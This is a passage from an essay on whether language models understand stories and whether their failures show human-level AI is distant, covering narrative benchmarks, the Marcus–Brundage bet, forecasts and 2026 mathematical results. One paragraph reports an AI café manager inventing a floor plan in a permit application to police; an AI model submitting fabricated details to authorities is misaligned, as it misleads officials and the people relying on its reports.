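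Another approach is to use stories that are unlikely to be in a model's training data. *Long Story Short* (2024) used short films for this reason, and NoCha used new novels. But new stories become less useful for this over time, because the training data of a 2026 model may include many reviews of books from 2023 and of the films in LF-VideoQA. Changing the characters' names is not a reliable solution, because Karpinska and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo could recognize a novel even after other researchers had swapped the names.

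FlawedFictions uses altered stories, so a model can't have memorized where the plot holes are. But the originals are old and freely available online, so a model that has memorized one might detect that the new version is different without detecting that it contradicts itself.

Karpinska and colleagues also kept most of their questions secret, as Davis did with his later Winograd schemas. Writing new questions about new books for every generation of models is probably the best protection, but it is expensive. The NoCha team spent $3,330 on its data and about $8,000 on running the commercial models.

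### What hardly anyone tests

A model could do well on all these tests and still miss much of what readers get from a novel. Hamilton and colleagues surveyed narrative tests and sorted them into four groups. Of the tests with available data, 19 dealt with the story itself, meaning its characters, plot and setting. Five dealt with how the story is arranged, including its order and suspense, and five with its context, such as its genre and author. Only two dealt with the narrator's perspective and style.

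Researchers have done the most work on characters. Several tests measure how well models understand characters' emotions, motives and beliefs, though even these often cover only part of the task. The survey found no tests for figurative language or allusion. It found one for suspense but none for curiosity or surprise, so no test in the survey measured whether a model can tell why a plot twist works.

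Surprise is hard to test because a twist that amazes one reader may be obvious to another. Yet all but two of the tests assumed that each question has a single right answer. A better test might give a model the first half of a book, record its predictions, and compare them with those of many human readers at the same point. The book could not be in the model's training data, or the predictions might reflect the actual ending.

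### Reading fiction and writing it

In late 2026 observers still found models weak at writing fiction. Dull prose or a predictable plot is little evidence that a model can't follow a story someone else wrote, because most people who can follow a detective novel couldn't write a good one. Winston might still have taken the weakness as a sign of poor understanding, since he treated telling and understanding stories as parts of one ability.

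Contradictions are more relevant, because a writer has to remember what has already happened to avoid them. Ahuja and colleagues had several models summarize fairy tales or retell them in modern settings, then ran their best plot-hole detector on both the originals and the models' versions. It flagged a contradiction in 31% of the originals chosen for summarizing and in 45% of the summaries by the most consistent model. For the retellings, it flagged 14% of the originals and between 27% and 53% of the new versions, depending on the model. The detector makes mistakes, so the increases matter more than the exact percentages.

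In one of the fairy tales, a dragon's brothers wake him partway through a year-long sleep, and he chases the prince. A model's summary left out the brothers, so the dragon was supposed to be asleep when he chased the prince. The model may not have understood that the chase depended on his waking up, or it may have understood but cut the wrong detail to save space. One way to find out is to show the model its own summary and ask what is wrong with it. If it can identify the missing event, the mistake is in its writing rather than its understanding.

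These were short pieces by older models. *Lost in Stories* (2026) introduced a similar test for long stories. Models write stories from prompts, and another model looks for contradictions and sorts them by type.

Training may explain part of the difference between reading and writing. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) surveys research that applies theories of narrative to language models. It finds that researchers almost always generate stories by prompting an existing model and have no established way to train one for the task. Correct answers are easy to reward in training, but it is hard to judge automatically whether a chapter is good.

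*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) describes one attempt to get around this problem. A model generates a plan for the next chapter of a real book from information about the earlier ones. The reward is higher when the plan makes the author's actual chapter easier to predict. This gives training a definite target, but it also rewards imitating one author's choice when another might have worked just as well.

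### Two readings of the same scores

A skeptic can argue that models still depend on what usually happens. They did worse on invented worlds than on historical ones, mistook bluffs for plot holes and had trouble with beliefs about other people's beliefs. Their scores were lowest when the evidence was spread over a whole book. On this view, a model has a very large collection of something like Schank's scripts, and it can no longer follow a story that departs from them.

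On a favorable reading, the models often understood the relevant scene but could not find it. This would explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro improved so much when it was given the right frames. Ou and Lapata also improved models' answers about novels by giving them an outline of the plotlines and letting them look up scenes as needed. People missed 16% to 24% of the items in the tests of films and plot holes, so a model doesn't need a perfect score to match them.

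The evidence for the favorable reading is mixed, because letting a model search does not always help. In LF-VideoQA, a model did worse when it could search the film for relevant moments than when it received frames from the whole film with all the subtitles.

NoCha partially tests the two readings, and its results suggest that both were partly right in 2024. For four collections of short stories, Karpinska and colleagues gave models either the whole book or only the story that a claim was about. Claude 3 Opus did up to 44.5 percentage points worse with the whole book, so irrelevant text made it misjudge many claims that it could otherwise judge correctly. But every model also made many mistakes when given only the story.

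To find out which is closer to the truth now, researchers would need to test this year's strongest models and human readers on the same unpublished novels. Half the questions could be about events readers would expect, and half about events they would not. The researchers could also borrow the design of Fiction.liveBench, which, according to Epoch AI, uses versions of each story shortened to several lengths, with the important details kept, to see how a model's answers change as the text gets longer.

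If the skeptics are right, models should do worse than people on the unexpected events even in the shortest versions. If the favorable reading is right, models should match people on the short versions and fall behind only as the text gets longer, and notes or a search tool should close much of the gap. If models matched people on unexpected events even in the full novels, the skeptics could still say, as Searle would, that the models understood nothing, but not that they were unable to follow the story.

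## Third dispute: do past failures show that human-level AI is far off?

In the latest film tests that include human scores, models still trailed people. Skeptics have often cited gaps like this to argue that human-level AI is not near. But a test shows only what a system can do at the time. A forecast based on a failure also needs a reason to expect the failure to last, such as a long record of slow progress or a missing ingredient that nobody knows how to supply.

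### Forecasts that missed

Many skeptics start with the forecasts of the field's founders. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and in 1967 Minsky expected researchers to largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation.

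Skeptics have been wrong too. As Scott Alexander recalls on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that any program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it preferred writing poetry. Whereas Simon had underestimated how long the work would take, Hofstadter underestimated how much a program could do with only a few of a mind's abilities.

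Short-term forecasts have mostly been too optimistic. Jessica Taylor, who grades such forecasts every year, found in *2025 in AI predictions* that most forecasts for 2025 overestimated AI. Elon Musk, for example, had thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. Taylor warns that her sample is not representative, because people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to publish a forecast. Schank's 2015 prediction that machines would not think any time soon held for its first ten years by most definitions.

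Some predictions missed narrowly. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would in 2025 solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. That didn't happen, but OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

The record of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust confident optimists, but it is much less useful for estimating when human-level AI will arrive. People have been predicting it since the 1950s, so whenever it arrives, nearly all forecasts of an earlier date will have failed. The list of failures will therefore look much the same a year before human-level AI arrives as a century before.

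### The usual forms of the argument

*Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, by Robert Long and Asya Bergal, collects the published arguments. It comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. It leaves out arguments like Searle's, which concern what happens inside a machine rather than what it can do.

Some arguments are about the methods themselves. Marcus argued that intelligence depends on innate knowledge that engineers cannot yet build in, and that current methods need more data than anyone will be able to collect. Other critics argue that current methods can't produce a particular ability, such as building causal models of the world, recombining known parts, applying lessons from one task to another, or using common sense.

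Other skeptics argue from AI's history rather than its methods. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, pointed to tasks that researchers had set decades earlier and still not solved. He also compared AI to slow sciences such as the study of gravitational waves, which Einstein predicted in 1916 and physicists first detected 99 years later. Brooks expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years. The philosopher David Chalmers, who was not a skeptic, thought people should be more cautious about new forecasts because earlier ones that had seemed reasonable had failed, though he found it "not obvious just what moral should be drawn".

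These arguments are mostly about current methods, which Long and Bergal defined as those that need no "qualitatively new ideas". They therefore leave open how soon someone will have such ideas. Arguments from lack of progress also go out of date. The list of unsolved tasks included answering open-ended questions, which chatbots now do routinely.

### What would change Ernest Davis's mind

Davis gave an unusually clear skeptical forecast in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019). He said he would be surprised if AI reached human levels across the board within 50 years, which means by 2069. (He corrected himself: he would not be surprised, because he would be dead.)

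His reasons were that researchers did not know how to give computers a basic common-sense understanding of the world, did not know how to represent the meaning of language or of what a computer sees, and had no good theory of learning. He thought deep learning was not aimed at these problems and that the field would have to change direction before it could solve them. Even then, he expected the work to take decades.

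Davis said startling progress on understanding would change his timeline. He would be impressed by a program that could read basic narrative text and answer questions about it, or do the same with a film. He also mentioned a kind of science question he had designed to be easy for people and hard for computers.

Models now answer questions about basic narratives, though films remain harder. The progress on stories came from deep learning, without the turnaround that Davis thought necessary, so it is evidence against his reasoning as well as his predicted date. By his own account, his forecast should now be for an earlier date, but he did not say how much earlier.

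### Alexander and Marcus in 2022

Alexander and Marcus argued over how to interpret a series of improving models. Marcus had published lists of questions that GPT-2 got wrong, and Alexander pointed out that later models got most of them right. Marcus replied that correct answers had become more likely, but he saw no reason to think OpenAI had fixed the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world". In his view, the newer models had merely seen more data about how people use words. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4.

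Alexander declined the bet because he also expected the next model to make mistakes. The two men disagreed only about whether models would eventually stop making them, and lists of failures do little to settle that question.

Alexander's own argument compared the sizes of networks. GPT-2 had about a billion connection strengths and GPT-3 about 100 billion. He guessed that the brain has 100 trillion, an estimate he called irresponsible. On that guess, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. He couldn't see how this showed that a brain-sized network would fail.

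Alexander also asked a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had asked GPT-3. She got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%. He argued that children have all the parts of the brain that adults have, but do the same things less well and improve. He thought the ability to model the world might likewise emerge from simpler pattern-matching as a network grew.

One child is a very small sample, and she may have failed for different reasons than GPT-3 did. But the comparison weakens the inference that a system that makes absurd mistakes must lack an essential component. It doesn't prove that nothing essential is missing, since improvements may level off before they reach the adult standard. Alexander acknowledged this and put his confidence in his own view at close to 50%.

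He ended with five forecasts. The last three concern the first system that most people agree is AGI.

| Alexander's forecast | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a language model appears that Marcus admits is significantly better | 97% | True in substance: current models pass the tests that GPT-3 failed |
| Before 2030, a model makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and might beat a ten-year-old | 66% | Apparently true for written questions like those Marcus used |
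| The first AGI descends from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Open |
| It also does without a shift to neurosymbolic parts that people deliberately add | 66% | Open, and people may disagree about whether a coding agent's harness counts |
| It needs no further major shift in method at all | 40% | Open, though reinforcement learning for reasoning may already count as one |

Alexander has done better than Marcus on the narrow question of whether such mistakes would go away. The forecasts about AGI depend on an event that has not happened, or at least most people do not agree that it has.

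### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

On December 30, 2024, Marcus made his bet with Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At these odds, the bet favors Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%.

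A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide. The tasks should not require ten completely separate systems, though some tailoring is fine. The judges may count a task as done if AI could do it at modest cost, for instance $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks, even if nobody has tried. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

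| Task | Evidence to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about its characters | Models trailed people in the latest tests with human scores |
| 2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | The models of 2024 fell well short; today's are much stronger |
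| 3. Write engaging obituaries and short biographies of *New York Times* quality, with no invented facts | Awaits judges |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Scores up to 99.1% on simple games with unfamiliar rules |
| 5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Awaits judges |
| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language | Agents write large programs, but not reliably without bugs |
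| 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and nonfiction, with little or no human help | Observers still find the fiction weak |
| 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help | Awaits judges, but the weakness in fiction is a bad sign |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Major theorems in mathematics; awaits judges |
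| 10. Turn arbitrary written proofs into a form that a computer can check | Very strong, including Fermat's Last Theorem |

Brundage wins only if AI fails no more than two tasks. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, AI has to succeed at all the others, including the film.

Tasks 3 and 5 combine something easy to check with something hard to check. A program can look up every case in a legal brief to confirm that it exists, but the judges must decide whether the brief is persuasive. The word "reliably" may matter most in task 6. By early 2026, programmers were posting entire games and apps that Claude had built from a short prompt, but a program can run well and still contain bugs.

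Early on, 54 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor graded him correct, though she thought AI could perhaps do the reading task by then. The strongest evidence for Brundage came later, in mathematics.

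### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Task 10 once looked like one of the hardest. Mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians, who fill in the obvious steps, much as readers do with a story about a birthday party, but a computer needs every step written out. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, together with Mathlib, its large shared library of mathematics.

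In September 2026, a model at Anthropic finished translating the 129-page published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the model took 11 days and needed limited human guidance. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been working on his own Lean proof of the theorem, congratulated Anthropic in Xena's *FLT* (2026) and noted that the translation completed a list of 100 theorems that people had been formalizing for 20 years.

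After a mathematician raised concerns about the wording of task 10, Marcus and Brundage narrowed the task. The program must now correctly translate all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, but the background for each paper must already be in a library or need little extra reading. Fermat's Last Theorem was harder than such papers in most respects, but succeeding once doesn't guarantee getting all 20 right.

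The translation must also match the original. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution as both a paper and a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but by a different proof. That is enough to settle the mathematics but would not satisfy task 10.

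Task 9 requires discovery. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model had tried about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

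One of the papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis. The important points where the zeta function equals zero all lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that they lie exactly on its center line. Before October, nobody had ruled out more than a sliver at each edge, which narrows farther up the strip. The model ruled out an eighth of the strip on each side.

The result limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. The number of primes below *x* is now known to differ from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*<sup>7/8</sup>, and the full hypothesis would lower this limit to about *x*<sup>1/2</sup>. For *x* = 10<sup>16</sup>, the limits are roughly 100 trillion and 100 million.

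Six weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the full hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean, which he had found with Claude. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and ran several independent checking programs on it.

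Forecasters had not expected a solution so soon. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some had recently predicted 2035, and that Terence Tao, perhaps the world's leading mathematician, had suggested a month earlier that people and AI might solve it by 2050. The problem had been open for 167 years. This counts against the comparison with slow sciences, because how long the problem had been open turned out to be a poor guide to how much longer it would take.

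### Does the mathematics generalize?

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it was a sign of AGI. He argued mainly that a brilliant mathematician had guided the work, and that it depended on Lean and Mathlib, which people had built over many years and which are little use in biology or business. He compared it to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, an impressive feat that did not lead to much else.

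The first reason holds for the Riemann hypothesis. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* describes about six weeks of collaboration in which Alpöge chose the directions and Claude proposed and developed arguments, though he says Claude far surpassed him in the final stages. His role may disqualify the proof from task 9, which allows little or no human involvement.

The October results are better evidence of independent work. Mowshowitz explains in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model found most of them from a single prompt, using about three hours' worth of computing for each solution. The partial result on the Riemann hypothesis was one of the few exceptions.

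The second reason, the dependence on Lean, is harder to assess. When OpenAI released its results, Marcus (2026) fairly complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the company had not explained its method. He thought the system might be a real step toward AGI or only a clever use of Lean with "no generality whatsoever".

An earlier result suggests that Lean is not the whole explanation. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July review of the year's evidence, podcast host Rob Wiblin notes that the model used ordinary written reasoning, without any mathematical software.

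Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, drew the opposite conclusion to Marcus's. In a comment that appears in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that the methods should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including improving AI.

Marcus and Yudkowsky agree that mathematics is special because a computer can check the answers. They disagree about how many other fields are like this. If AI research is testable enough, AI could help fix its own remaining weaknesses, including in areas that are hard to test. Otherwise, AI may remain much better at mathematics than at everything else.

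The judges of task 9 will also have to decide what counts as a paradigm shift. Leech and colleagues rated at least three of the October results at the level of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. But in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of them, although he expected uses to follow once people understood the ideas.

The Riemann proof may take a while to understand, since Alpöge's attempt at a readable version came to more than 250,000 pages. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł objects that mathematics is about why something is true, which the proof does not explain at all. James Maynard, a Fields medalist, thinks it could rank among the greatest mathematical results once people understand it. A proof that nobody can learn from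 is a strange paradigm shift, but the bet does not require a discovery to be intelligible.

### Messy work and learning on the job

Skeptics now have a better case outside mathematics. Most jobs have vague goals, odd interruptions and results that take months to appear, so companies can't easily train a model to do them by rewarding correct answers. Wiblin considers this the strongest argument against near-term AGI and lists several attempts to measure the problem, with results as of mid-2026.

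Models improved greatly on GDPval, a set of well-defined office tasks from 44 occupations. In September 2025, the best model beat human professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though by then the graders were AI models rather than people.

Models did much worse at running a simulated vending-machine business. Starting with $500, they typically finished with about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier. The designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000.

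The company Andon Labs also put AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas, arranged the electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for permission to seat customers outdoors. But it invented the floor plan for that application, sometimes forgot to order food, and bought 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. An AI-managed shop in San Francisco went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months.

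Many new cafés also lose money under human managers, so the balances alone prove little. Buying the eggs is more telling. It is the kind of mistake that interested Schank, because avoiding it requires connecting what one buys with what one can do with it. A language model can easily explain that raw eggs need cooking, but apparently it doesn't always use that knowledge while managing a café.

Even in programming, where models are strongest, average success rates hide the tasks that models never complete. METR measures how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. By mid-2026 this was roughly 12 to 24 hours, and it had been doubling every four months. But METR's rule of thumb is that a model always succeeds at about a third of tasks of this length, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest, so an employer would still need programmers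 for that work.

Another common objection is that models do not learn on the job as a new employee does. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 commentators thought this was one of several obstacles that would hold AI agents back. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the agents "slop" and expected that making them work would take another decade. Two months later he tried a new generation and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had solved learning on the job in the meantime. Models had instead become reliable enough at each step to finish long tasks.

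Human-level AI may still need to learn on the job, since it would be hard to keep employing someone who forgot each day's lessons. But the episode shows that it is risky to assume a real weakness must be fixed before the next advance can happen.

Skeptics also cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. About three-quarters of the respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence that the scaling hypothesis was a minority view among researchers, but weak evidence about timing, because someone who thinks AGI needs a new idea may also expect that idea to come soon. The respondents also answered before the advances of late 2025 and 2026.

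### Current forecasts and how to test them

Forecasts still differ by decades. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2026 that the company was 70% to 80% of the way to AGI and would get there within a couple of years, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Marcus replied that he had been hearing for 25 years that the solution would come next year with a little more data.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in 2025 in which AGI arrives in 2027. A year later, its members graded their predictions. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they expected, and that they moved their AGI forecast to between 2029 and 2032.

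In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether AGI forecasts can be graded, Lee (2026) compares two of them. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicted in October 2026 that AGI would arrive in 2027, but did not define AGI. LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, defined it as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel's median forecast in spring 2026 was 2050.

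Some of the disagreement is therefore about definitions. Brundage could win his bet with a system that still falls short of LEAP's standard, which covers nearly all office work. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results.

| Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Brundage: eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027 | The judges accept seven or fewer |
| *State of AI Report*: AGI in 2027 | No system comes close to LEAP's standard by the end of 2027 |
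| AI Futures Project: AGI between 2029 and 2032 | No such system by the end of 2032 |
| LEAP: median of 2050 | A system meets its standard by about 2030 |
| Davis: not before 2069 | Human-level AI at any earlier date |

Some of these results would be stronger evidence than others. If Brundage loses because the screenplays are dull, people who expect AGI in the 2030s will have little reason to change their minds. A median of 2050 leaves half the probability for earlier years, so an arrival in 2030 would count against LEAP's members only to the extent that they had thought it unlikely. Anyone who says in 2026 that human-level AI is more than ten years away will be wrong if it arrives by the end of 2036.

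The messy tasks should provide some evidence sooner. If METR's trend continues, models will be able to handle programming tasks about 180 times as long at the end of 2028 as in July 2026. Wiblin said that a profitable AI-run shop that could compete with human managers would be a big sign that AGI was close. The skeptics will have lost their best current evidence if such shops are common by the end of 2028. If AI managers are still making mistakes such as buying eggs they can't cook, progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to other work more slowly than the optimists assume.
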